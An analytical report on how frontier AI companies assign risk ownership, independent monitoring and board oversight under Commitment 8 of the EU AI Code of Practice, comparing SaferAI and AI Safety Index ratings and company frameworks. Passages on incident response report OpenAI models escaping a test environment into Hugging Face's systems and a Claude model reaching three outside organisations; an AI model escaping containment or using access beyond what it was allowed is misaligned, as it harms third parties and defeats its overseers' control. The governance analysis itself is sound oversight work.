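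On governance, Anthropic scored 49%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. Google DeepMind scored 12%, below the median of 20%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 75%, and the gap between this best-of-peers score and the median was wider for governance than for any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt governance practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. The best-of-peers score supports their view of governance, since it counts only commitments that some AI company has already made.

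SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in other industries and left a mapping to the Code for future work, so its percentages do not measure compliance with the Code. Its governance score also includes matters outside Commitment 8, such as sharing information with governments.

The study acknowledges three main limits:

- A framework may not match practice. A company with strong controls and a thin document gets too low a score, and one that breaks detailed promises gets too high a score.
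- The criteria test whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. A promise of an outside audit earns credit even if the auditor lacks expertise.
- The scoring involves judgement, particularly at the boundary between 25% and 50%.

SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so G42's second place deserves some caution. SaferAI scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 rather than the compliance framework because it found the older document more comprehensive.

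SaferAI first published ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and later rescored companies that had changed their documents. The scores for Anthropic and OpenAI therefore reflect documents in force when the Code came out, while those for Google and xAI reflect versions from August and September 2025. None of the scores cover documents from 2026.

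### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of evidence. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected public documents, news reports and survey replies on nine companies and sorted them under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets are more useful here than its grades. In both the late 2025 and the 2026 editions, the sheets set passages from each company's documents beside Measures 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3, which is the nearest thing to a public comparison of companies against Commitment 8. But the institute gave reviewers the Code's text as context, not as a marking scheme, and it split the relevant material between two grades. Roles, audit and oversight come under "safety frameworks", and most of the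 whistleblowing evidence comes under "governance and accountability".

| Company | SaferAI: risk governance | Index 2026: safety frameworks | Index 2026: governance and accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 49% | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | 25% | Not covered | Not covered |
| Amazon | 21% | Not covered | Not covered |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Meta | 15% | C- | D+ |
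| Google DeepMind | 12% | C | C- |
| Mistral | No framework to score | F | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI score highest on both scales. Google DeepMind ranks last among the companies in this table that SaferAI scored, but third in the Index. This is probably because its framework reveals little about governance, and the Index also draws on other sources. Mistral's F largely reflects missing documents. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice.

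The 2026 sheets are already out of date. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also missed some documents that were public by then. It lists OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but not the governance framework published six days before the cut-off. It uses a text from August 2025 for xAI, and version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy instead of 3.3.

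### A disagreement about OpenAI

SaferAI gave OpenAI 25% for its speak-up culture because the Preparedness Framework refers to a whistleblower policy but does not promise to protect people from retaliation. The Index credits OpenAI for that policy, a separate document called the Raising Concerns Policy, which prohibits retaliation.

Both readings are accurate, but they serve different purposes. SaferAI assessed all public documents in 2024 but now considers only frameworks, because they are formal, continuing commitments and because large companies publish more documents of other kinds. This makes the ranking of twelve companies fairer, but it works less well for Measure 8.3, which does not require the promise to appear in any particular document.

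An assessor should therefore give OpenAI credit for the separate policy. But check 16 is about whether a company *refrains* from retaliation, and a policy shows only that it has promised to. Without evidence about how OpenAI treated people who raised concerns, the policy supports a verdict of "partly met". SaferAI's low score is still useful, but only as a sign of how little information the framework itself gives employees about their protection.

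### The verdict scale

Four verdicts are enough to distinguish a company that says nothing about a duty from one that fails to meet it. The examples below apply them to check 5, which requires a monitoring executive who does not run research or products.

| Verdict | Public evidence | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Met | Specific evidence covers the whole check, and no credible evidence points the other way | A current document gives the job to the finance chief, who runs neither research nor products |
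| Partly met | Evidence covers part of the check, or supports a promise but not the conduct that the check requires | The company names a monitoring executive but does not disclose her other duties |
| Not shown | Public documents are silent or only repeat the Code's wording | The company writes that responsibilities are clear |
| Contradicted | Credible evidence establishes that the arrangement is missing or that the company acted against it | The only monitoring executive is also the head of research |

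A current, specific document can be enough to rate the checks on structure (1 to 6) as "met", but "met" here means only that the company has given someone the job. Checks on resources and behaviour also need evidence of what the company does in practice. Check 18, on records for the AI Office, will nearly always be rated "not shown", because outsiders cannot request the records.

A verdict of "Contradicted" requires a company's own document or admission, an official finding, or detailed reporting with more than one source. An isolated lapse, such as tests that finish three days late, is not enough. The verdict does not always mean a breach, because checks 3 to 6 are not compulsory. Meta has not signed the Code, so its verdicts show only how closely its arrangements match the Code.

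The first set of verdicts uses documents that were public by the end of July 2025, and the second uses those in force at the start of December 2026. The Act's duties did not yet apply in July 2025, so the first set is only a baseline. Any improvement since then is not necessarily due to the Code, because SB 53 took effect between the two dates and prompted several of the new documents.

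## Who decides whether a model goes ahead, and which executive can challenge the decision

In Commitment 4, signatories have promised to base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on its assessed risks, but the commitment does not specify who in the company decides. Commitment 8 partly answers this question. The executives who own systemic risk (check 4) manage both the risks and the process for assessing them, so they would normally make the final decision. The executive who supports and monitors that process (check 5), and who must not also run research or products, is the obvious person to challenge their decision.

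Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each said who gives final approval, but none has clearly made an executive outside research and product development responsible for checking that decision.

### Anthropic's two approvers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve the company's main decisions about severe risk. Anthropic has promised to have such an officer since the first version of its policy in 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The current rules are in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December.

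Version 3.4 ties the decision to a Risk Report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months to describe the dangers of its models and explain whether the benefits justify them. Each report goes through four steps:

1. Internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the officer read the report along with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development and deployment can go ahead.
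4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors.

The one exception is that the board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger from other developers.

The policy does not cover disagreement between the two approvers. Both have to approve the report, so presumably either can block it, which would give the officer a veto over the chief executive.

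The officer has five other listed duties: proposing changes to the policy, interpreting it, checking major contracts against it, overseeing its implementation (including whether it has enough resources), and handling reports of violations.

### What changed between versions 2.2 and 3.4

The same two people made the decision in July 2025, under version 2.2. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), one of the evidence sheets behind its company grades, describes their decision going to the board and the Trust before the company proceeded. Under version 3.4, the board and the Trust normally hear about a decision after the approvers have made it, so a model could go ahead before any outside director has read the report.

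The officer's mandate also looks narrower. In 2025 the officer was responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by ensuring that the policy was well designed and that staff followed it. Now the officer is responsible for implementing the policy. The change may just be tidier drafting, but the older mandate gave the officer a clearer basis for objecting to a dangerous plan that the policy allowed.

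Both approvers now have more discretion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3 dropped this unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

Anthropic's firmest promises to delay a model now depend on its competitors. For example, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay that model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Someone has to judge whether the evidence is clear, and questions about how to apply the policy go to the officer. Because the policy has fewer fixed limits in 2026 than it had in 2025, more depends on the people applying it, and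 it is more valuable to have someone independent who can challenge their decisions.

The policy also does not require the four-step process for analyses published between Risk Reports. A Risk Report does not accompany every release, but Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also has to publish one within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

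For an individual release, the main provision is the officer's duty to approve "relevant" decisions on development and deployment, but the policy does not define which ones count. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on review before internal deployment, so the company does have some procedure for internal use.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the officer oversaw the decision that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not need a comprehensive capability assessment, because it was not "notably more capable" than earlier models. Anthropic instead relied on automated tests and comparisons with those models. The interpretation of "notably more capable" therefore determined how thoroughly Anthropic would test the model.

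More recently, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The delay went against Anthropic's commercial interest. The company had made its stock market debut eleven days earlier, so the timing was probably awkward. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic's leadership will sometimes hold a model back, but much weaker evidence about whether another executive can challenge the chief executive, because Amodei chose to slow down and nobody needed to overrule him.

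### Who the officer is, and whether that person runs research

Version 3.4 does not name the officer. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, who remained chief technology officer. Kaplan may no longer hold the post.

Whether this arrangement satisfies the Code's independence rule depends on Kaplan's work as chief science officer. If he directs the research that produces new models, he cannot be the monitor under check 5, and Anthropic would lose the presumption for the whole of Measure 8.1 unless another executive qualifies. His title suggests that he does direct it, as does the earlier choice of McCandlish, since a chief technology officer at an AI company is usually close to model development. But some chief scientists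 advise and publish without running a department, and version 3.4 neither describes the officer's other work nor bars the officer from running research.

Check 5 is best judged "partly met" at both dates. Anthropic has a monitoring officer with specific duties, but it is unclear whether that person is independent of research. The verdict would change to "contradicted" if a company document confirmed that the officer runs model research, and would move close to "met" if one showed that the post had gone to, say, the general counsel.

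Even then, two smaller problems would remain. The presumption requires a member of the executive management body, but the policy describes the officer as "a designated member of staff", so Anthropic could appoint someone who isn't a top executive. The monitor's role also includes conducting risk assessments, but at Anthropic internal specialists conduct them and the officer approves them. The policy does not specify whom the specialists report to.

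Approving launches does not, by itself, seem to make an officer responsible for product development. One could argue that it does, but that reading would disqualify any risk officer with the power to stop a launch, and companies could then comply more easily by giving the officer less power.

Anthropic does better on ownership. Amodei is an executive responsible for research and products, and he personally approves the risk assessment. However, the policy does not identify managers below him who own particular risks, such as misuse in biology or sabotage by the company's own models. It mentions specialists who draft reports. Check 4, on ownership, is therefore "partly met" in both years. These findings also come from Anthropic's voluntary policy, and its separate compliance framework may allocate the roles in more detail.

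### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence about a model and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines "leadership" as the chief executive or someone he designates, and gives leadership the power to appoint the group's members. A board committee receives information about decisions and can reverse them.

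For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI first compiled the results of internal and external tests into a Capabilities Report. After the group concluded that the model reached the company's High threshold, the Preparedness Team wrote a second report, this one on the safeguards that outside testers had tried to defeat. The group therefore had two chances to object, first over how dangerous the model was and then over whether the safeguards were good enough. It may also ask independent experts for an opinion before a model is deployed.

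The group resembles the third invented company described earlier, whose advisers review test results but hold no executive post. It supports and monitors risk management, so OpenAI can argue that it meets the duty in Measure 8.1 in another way. But check 5 requires an executive who is separate from research and products. The chief executive appoints the group's members and can reject its advice, so the group is a weak substitute for such an executive.

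OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, does not fill this gap. Section 6, on responsibility, assigns duties to companies within the group, not to executives. OpenAI Ireland is responsible for complying with the Code, and OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. Regulators can see which company to contact, but employees still do not know whom to tell about a worrying test result.

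OpenAI's framework does not identify who approves a model. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. When the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for further development, internal use or release, and OpenAI records why. The framework mentions the advisory group's recommendations as one influence on that record.

The framework's most specific list of posts covers who may propose changes to it: the advisory group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department oversees those changes, and factors it considers also help determine when OpenAI assesses whether the framework is still adequate. OpenAI also mentions continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk management follows the framework.

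At least two people on this list, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel, could plausibly monitor risk management if the company gave them the staff and technical help, since they probably do not run research or products. But their right to propose an amendment does not oblige them to examine a launch. The heads of safety systems and preparedness know more about the models, though their independence would depend on whether they report to the head of research and whether their teams also help build new models.

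OpenAI is rated "partly met" on both ownership and monitoring, in July 2025 and in December 2026. On ownership, leadership makes the final decision, but the public documents do not assign particular risks to managers below that level. On monitoring, OpenAI has a working advisory group and, since 2026, a public description of compliance reviews, but it has not named an executive responsible for either.

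### Google DeepMind's councils

In July 2025, Google DeepMind had the most elaborate set of named committees. Under version 2.0 of its framework, then in force, the company would draw up a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, meaning that tests suggested the model was approaching a dangerous capability. According to the Future of Life Institute, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the plan. Google's examples were the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework.

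Google introduced the councils with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so it did not promise that any particular council would review any particular plan. The councils' approval applied to the response plan. The passage does not establish who made the final decision to release a model, or what happened if councils disagreed about a plan.

Monitoring was still only "partly met" in July 2025, because the AGI Safety Council carried out periodic reviews but the framework did not identify an independent executive on the council. Ownership was "not shown", because a committee that approves a plan is different from an executive who manages the risk every day.

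Both checks are rated "not shown" in December 2026 because version 3.0 dropped the councils' names and version 3.1 mostly restates the Code on responsibility. If the councils still meet, Google could improve its rating considerably by publishing a paragraph on who chairs them, what they approve and whether they can stop a release.

### Meta, xAI and three other companies

Under Meta's July 2025 framework, a team assessed the risk that remained after safeguards. Research and product teams then reviewed the results, with a multidisciplinary group joining "as needed", and a leadership team decided whether to approve the release, ask for more tests or stop. The Future of Life Institute could not establish who belonged to that leadership team.

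The order of review is a weakness in this process. The people who built the model always reviewed the results, but the broader group, which was more likely to bring an outside view, took part only when someone thought it necessary. If the same research and product managers made that judgement, they could choose whether to face a challenge. Meta's arrangement for owning risk was partly visible, because senior leaders made the decision, but its arrangement for monitoring risk was not. Meta replaced this framework in April 2026, so these findings apply only to 2025.

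xAI took almost the opposite approach in August 2025. It promised to designate risk owners who would be responsible for proactively mitigating the risks assigned to them. This is a good start on ownership, and more specific than anything in Google's framework. But xAI did not identify the owners' rank, and the Code expects them to include executives who run research or products.

xAI also left out the decision itself. It linked deployment to benchmark thresholds and could limit some functions to trusted users, but it did not explain who would weigh the results. It added that the expected benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Any company might reasonably reach that conclusion about an imperfect test. If nobody is clearly responsible for reaching it, however, the exception can swallow the threshold. The framework identified no person or body to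 monitor the process. As with Meta, these findings apply only to 2025, because xAI has since replaced the document.

In their early 2025 frameworks, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 each set out a different way of deciding whether a model goes ahead. Microsoft left the final decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates. Delegation is compatible with the Code if someone keeps track of who holds the authority for each model.

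Amazon sent any result above a critical threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president responsible for the team developing the model. The senior vice-president is the kind of owner the Code describes. The other two could challenge the decision, but receiving the result does not oblige them to.

G42 created a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of its general counsel, its head of technology risk and two senior officers for responsible AI. On paper, it came closest of the three to meeting check 5, since none of those posts suggests responsibility for research or products. Despite its name, the board was a committee of managers, so it counts as monitoring rather than oversight by directors.

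The table gives verdicts for the five companies whose decision routes the sections above examine in most detail.

| Company and document | Ownership (check 4) | Support and monitoring (check 5) | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, policy 2.2 (July 2025) | Partly met | Partly met | The officer was also chief science officer |
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 (December 2026) | Partly met | Partly met | No named officer and no bar on running research |
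| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (July 2025) | Partly met | Partly met | The advisory group has no independent executive in charge |
| OpenAI, both frameworks (December 2026) | Partly met | Partly met | Section 6 names companies, not executives |
| Google DeepMind, framework 2.0 (July 2025) | Not shown | Partly met | Councils appear only as examples |
| Google DeepMind, framework 3.1 (December 2026) | Not shown | Not shown | The text repeats the Code |
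| Meta, framework 1.1 (July 2025) | Partly met | Not shown | Unknown leadership team |
| xAI, framework of August 2025 | Partly met | Not shown | No defined decision-maker |

### Should one officer both decide and monitor?

A serious argument for Anthropic's arrangement is that an officer whose approval is required can stop a launch without persuading anyone, whereas an adviser can be overruled even when right.

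Suppose testers find, the day before a release, that a model gives much more help with biological weapons than earlier tests suggested. At Anthropic, the officer could stop the launch by withholding approval, assuming the release needs it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could recommend a delay, but leadership could reject it. The board committee could then reverse leadership's decision if it heard about the disagreement in time.

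Combining the roles can also save time, because the officer already knows the evidence. Relatively few people can tell whether a test has drawn out a model's full abilities, and many of them work in research. Someone from outside research might be independent enough to object but not know when an objection is necessary.

At Anthropic, an officer's authority may also come from being a co-founder, as Kaplan and McCandlish both are. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, a company belonging to its seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A chief executive would probably find it harder to ignore a fellow founder than an ordinary risk manager. But a founder also has unusually strong reasons to want the company to succeed, so the officer might share Amodei's enthusiasm for a launch.

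The strongest argument against combining the roles concerns what happens after the decision. An officer who has approved a release must then watch for signs that it was unsafe, which would also be evidence of the officer's own mistake. At Anthropic, the officer also interprets the policy and, together with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The two could approve a release based on a lenient reading of an unclear rule, then propose a revision that makes that reading official. The board has to approve the revision, but the same two people would be presenting it.

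Anthropic recognises part of this problem. Staff can take a suspected breach of the policy to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the officer's own conduct. The protection is weaker for decisions about models. The board and the Trust see the internal criticism along with the report, and at least 200 employees can read the report without redactions. Until July, all staff with regular clearance could do so. These readers can object, but none of them is responsible for producing a second opinion.

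The Code deals with a narrower conflict. It separates the monitor from research and product work, where the pressure to launch comes from, but does not forbid the monitor a veto. Anthropic could therefore keep the officer's power to block a launch and give the post to an executive with no research responsibilities. That person would need a technical staff, which would cost money and might slow some decisions. The delay should be tolerable for reports that appear every few months, and in an emergency an independent officer can say no as quickly as a chief scientist.

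This seems better than either company's present arrangement. Under it, OpenAI would make an executive, such as the chief compliance officer, responsible for monitoring. That executive would have help from the advisory group's experts and the right to take an objection straight to the board committee. A full veto would be stronger, but even the right to delay a launch until the committee had met would prevent leadership from settling a dispute by releasing the model.

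### Who owned the response to the Hugging Face break-in

Under the Code, owning a systemic risk includes managing the response to serious incidents. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of this because OpenAI had published its governance framework only two months earlier.

OpenAI describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan that begins when monitoring software, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press alerts the company to a possible incident. The plan sets out how to judge whether the event qualifies as an incident, how severe it is and which "appropriate internal teams" to notify. Response teams then contain the incident and investigate its cause, and the company works out whether it must inform the authorities. Afterwards it may hold a retrospective. The public text does not name an executive in charge of any of these stages.

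An owner would have been especially useful here because the break-in fits two plans. OpenAI's models left a test environment, which looks like an AI safety incident, and entered another company's systems, which looks like a cybersecurity incident. OpenAI has a separate response plan for the second kind. The security chief might lead under one plan and the head of preparedness under the other. During the first hours, someone has to decide which plan applies, order a halt to any agents still running, and contact Hugging Face. Even a good plan will not help much if each department assumes that the other is doing this.

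The division between OpenAI's companies adds a step to incident reporting. OpenAI Ireland is responsible for meeting the Code's deadlines, but it needs prompt and complete information from the people who ran the tests, and the framework does not specify who must provide it. Under the Code, which Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial web copy, a signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. It must then report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

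OpenAI could answer that the deadlines did not apply, because it is disputed whether the Act covers research. Its own framework suggests, though not decisively, that they did apply. Its risk processes cover models OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases" internal ones, where the danger comes from a model getting around oversight. A model that escapes from its test environment seems a clear example of that danger, but OpenAI has not specified which cases it means or who decides.

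Anthropic would face similar questions about the Claude model that gained access to three outside organisations. The company's voluntary policy does not assign incident response to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and it leaves additional legal requirements to separate documents.

For OpenAI, ownership of incident response is "not shown". The unpublished response plan may well name an executive, and the AI Office can demand a copy. It should also ask for records of who had the authority to stop the agents during the incident, when that person first heard about the break-in, and who decided what to tell the Irish company.

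## Board oversight of risk management

At nearly every company examined so far, executives make the final decision about a model, so someone above them has to check that their process works. This is the oversight role in check 3, and a board committee or another suitable independent body can fill it.

Board oversight covers the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk, not each launch, so a committee can provide it without approving models. But the committee must receive enough information, early enough, to notice when a process is failing, and it needs the authority to make executives fix it.

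### Notification, consultation, approval and veto

Companies promise to "share" decisions with their boards, "consult" them or seek their "approval". These words describe very different amounts of power.

| Authority | How it works | If the directors do nothing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | Executives tell the body what they have decided | The decision stands | Anthropic's board, for most risk reports |
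| Consultation | Executives or directors ask for the body's view first, but can disregard it | The decision goes ahead | Anthropic's Trust, on changes to the company's policy |
| Approval | The decision has no effect until the body agrees | The decision waits | Anthropic's board, on changes to the company's policy |
| Veto | The body can stop or reverse a decision that executives have made | The decision stands | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |

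Directors can stop a model's release if they have either approval or veto power, but the two put the work on different people. Executives must persuade directors to approve a release, whereas directors who only have a veto must spot the problem themselves and act before it is too late. That is hard for people who have other jobs and get most of their information from the executives they oversee. When approval is required, however, busy directors may sign reports they don't understand, and executives can then use the signature to defend the release.

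At Naver, a South Korean internet company that publishes a safety framework, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision on risks. Specialists discuss the risks first, and a working group chooses which ones to raise, so the directors see only the risks that the group selects.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, among the members. Altman left in September 2024, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI promised to brief the committee on the safety tests for major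 releases and gave it the power to delay a launch.

The committee therefore already had a veto in July 2025, but this power rested on OpenAI's own policies, which the company could rewrite.

That changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a memorandum with California's attorney general that lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The committee belongs to the foundation and can require changes to safety procedures or halt a release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

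The provision on thresholds is valuable because executives could otherwise answer any objection by saying that the model had passed. It also lets the committee act on a danger nobody thought to write a threshold for.

Delaware's attorney general, who also reviewed the restructuring, obtained a further condition that directors of the commercial company consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters. A director who votes to delay a profitable model on safety grounds therefore has a legal defense if investors complain.

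The committee's independence is less certain than its powers. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. But many of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considered the settlement stronger than earlier proposals but worried that the prospect of profit could sway directors with seats on both. The foundation also owns 26% of OpenAI, so it would share any loss the company suffers from a delay.

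There is also little evidence of how the committee uses its power. In a November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release. Outsiders cannot distinguish a committee that never needs its veto, because executives fix problems in advance, from one that is afraid to use it.

OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that its board could enforce a safety veto. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, so the episode did not test a safety veto, but it did show that a board can have a clear legal power and still be unable to enforce its decision. However, delaying one model is a much smaller step than firing a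 founder, and employees would probably tolerate it more easily.

The board of OpenAI Ireland has oversight "for EU purposes" but probably has little influence over a release decided in San Francisco. The committee has the real power. It sits in the US nonprofit, but that should not matter if its remit covers the models OpenAI offers in Europe, because the Code allows "another suitable independent body".

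OpenAI meets check 3 at both dates because it has assigned risk oversight to a specific committee and given that committee authority over executives. The AI Office could learn more about how the committee works in practice by asking when the committee heard about the Hugging Face break-in and what it told management to do.

### Who sits on Anthropic's board and Trust

Anthropic divides oversight between its board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and with no financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, so the Trust began with people the company's leaders already trusted. Kevin Frazier, a law professor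 at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

The trustees' main power is indirect. Their special class of stock, Class T, lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders control the election of the other three because their company holds 50.1% of the votes for those seats.

The Trust's four seats on Anthropic's seven-seat board form a majority only when all four are filled. In early October 2026, before the stock market listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed three directors from the Trust: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat was vacant. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his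 sister Daniela Amodei, its president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive could break a tie, so if the board had split evenly on whether to overrule Dario Amodei's decision about a model, he would have cast the deciding vote. Anthropic may have filled the seat or changed the rule since, but the example shows why an assessor should count the directors actually in office.

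The most relevant recent development is Anthropic's board committee on safety and risk. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the October filing, lists its members as Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither works for Anthropic and both hold Trust seats, so the committee is more independent than the full board, which Daniela Amodei chairs. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan runs a drug company, and judging whether trial results justify releasing a drug is fairly similar to deciding whether to release a model.

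The committee's name suggests that it has the oversight role, but Anthropic's current scaling policy, which took effect in July, does not mention the committee. A charter that put the risk reports and the scaling policy within the committee's remit would be enough to change the verdict on Anthropic to "met".

### From version 2.2 to version 3.4

The main change in Anthropic's policy was in when the directors and trustees hear about a decision.

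| Version | Date | What the board and the Trust could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | See a decision to deploy, with the report and feedback, before the company went ahead |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | See the decision promptly after executives approve a risk report; approve the report themselves if the case depends heavily on other developers' risks |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | As before, with regular briefings for the Trust and a say over outside reviewers |
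| 3.4 | July 2026 | No change to these powers |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to notify its directors and trustees "before moving forward", but not to get their approval. The advance notice was still useful because a director who disagreed could telephone the chief executive, call a meeting or ask the other directors to intervene before the model was released. Version 3.4 no longer guarantees directors this opportunity to act before release.

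The board had already stopped approving tests in advance before 2025. According to the changelog, version 2.0 replaced fixed tests with broader arguments about a model's abilities, partly because the best tests changed too often for advance approval. That reason is sensible, since directors are badly placed to judge individual tests. They could use the time they save to ask who chose the tests and why.

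The directors and trustees gained power in one respect. A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, but did not specify who would make that decision. Since version 3.0, the board and the Trust have had a vote whenever such a comparison with competitors, which the policy calls "marginal risk analysis", plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Executives are under the most commercial pressure in these cases, and the trustees otherwise have no direct vote on business decisions.

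The policy's weak point is the word "major", because it determines whether the directors get a vote. Suppose a report argues that a model is safe to release because its safeguards work well, and adds that a rival's model can do the same things anyway. The directors get a vote if the second argument is central, but only a copy of the report if it is a supporting one. The policy doesn't assign the board to decide which it is. Questions of interpretation go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two people whose decision the directors would be reviewing.

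GovAI suggested requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deployed any model above a certain level of capability. Executives could still dispute a test result, but this rule would be harder to avoid because rewording the justification would not remove the need for a vote. GovAI considered the burden of such commitments relatively small. They would add some delay, but few models would pass a high threshold, and the board could meet at short notice.

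The Trust also gained better information in April 2026, when Anthropic formally required regular briefings covering model training, test results and safeguards. The board receives quarterly updates on reports that staff may have broken the policy, including unfounded ones. Directors can learn things from repeated unfounded complaints about the same team that they would not learn from a risk report.

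### Whether stockholders can overrule the Trust

Critics have long argued that the Trust's powers last only as long as stockholders accept them. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, but it did not disclose the size required. Critics saw a risk that investors would remove the Trust the first time it cost them serious money.

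Anthropic replied that the Trust was an experiment and needed a failsafe in case its design failed. The required supermajority would also rise as the Trust gained power over more seats. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that nobody could repair a badly designed Trust, but outsiders cannot judge how strong the protection is without knowing the numbers and who holds the votes.

loops looked for the mechanism in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation as it stood before the listing and did not find one. The certificate let stockholders convert the Trust's special shares into ordinary ones only if the Trust agreed. The power to override the trustees must therefore have been in the Trust's own agreement, which was not public.

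The listing changed who has the most influence over the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. That makes a takeover by impatient outside investors less likely, but it creates a different problem under the Code because the founders include the chief executive, whose decisions the Trust is supposed to help oversee. The Trust is less independent if the people it oversees can remove its powers, even if they need their staff's support to do so.

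According to KSL, the filing explains that the provisions under which the Trust could lose its stock preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the company's rules on its public purpose. But those rules require them to balance that purpose against the interests of stockholders and other people the company affects, so a board that wanted to release a model would have a lot of discretion to do so.

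Mowshowitz's second criticism is that the Trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Its choice of directors so far supports this, since they are experienced executives and officials. However, Check 3 does not require technical expertise, which the Code covers under resources. A committee without specialists could still do its job if it had its own advisers.

### Whether being informed amounts to overseeing

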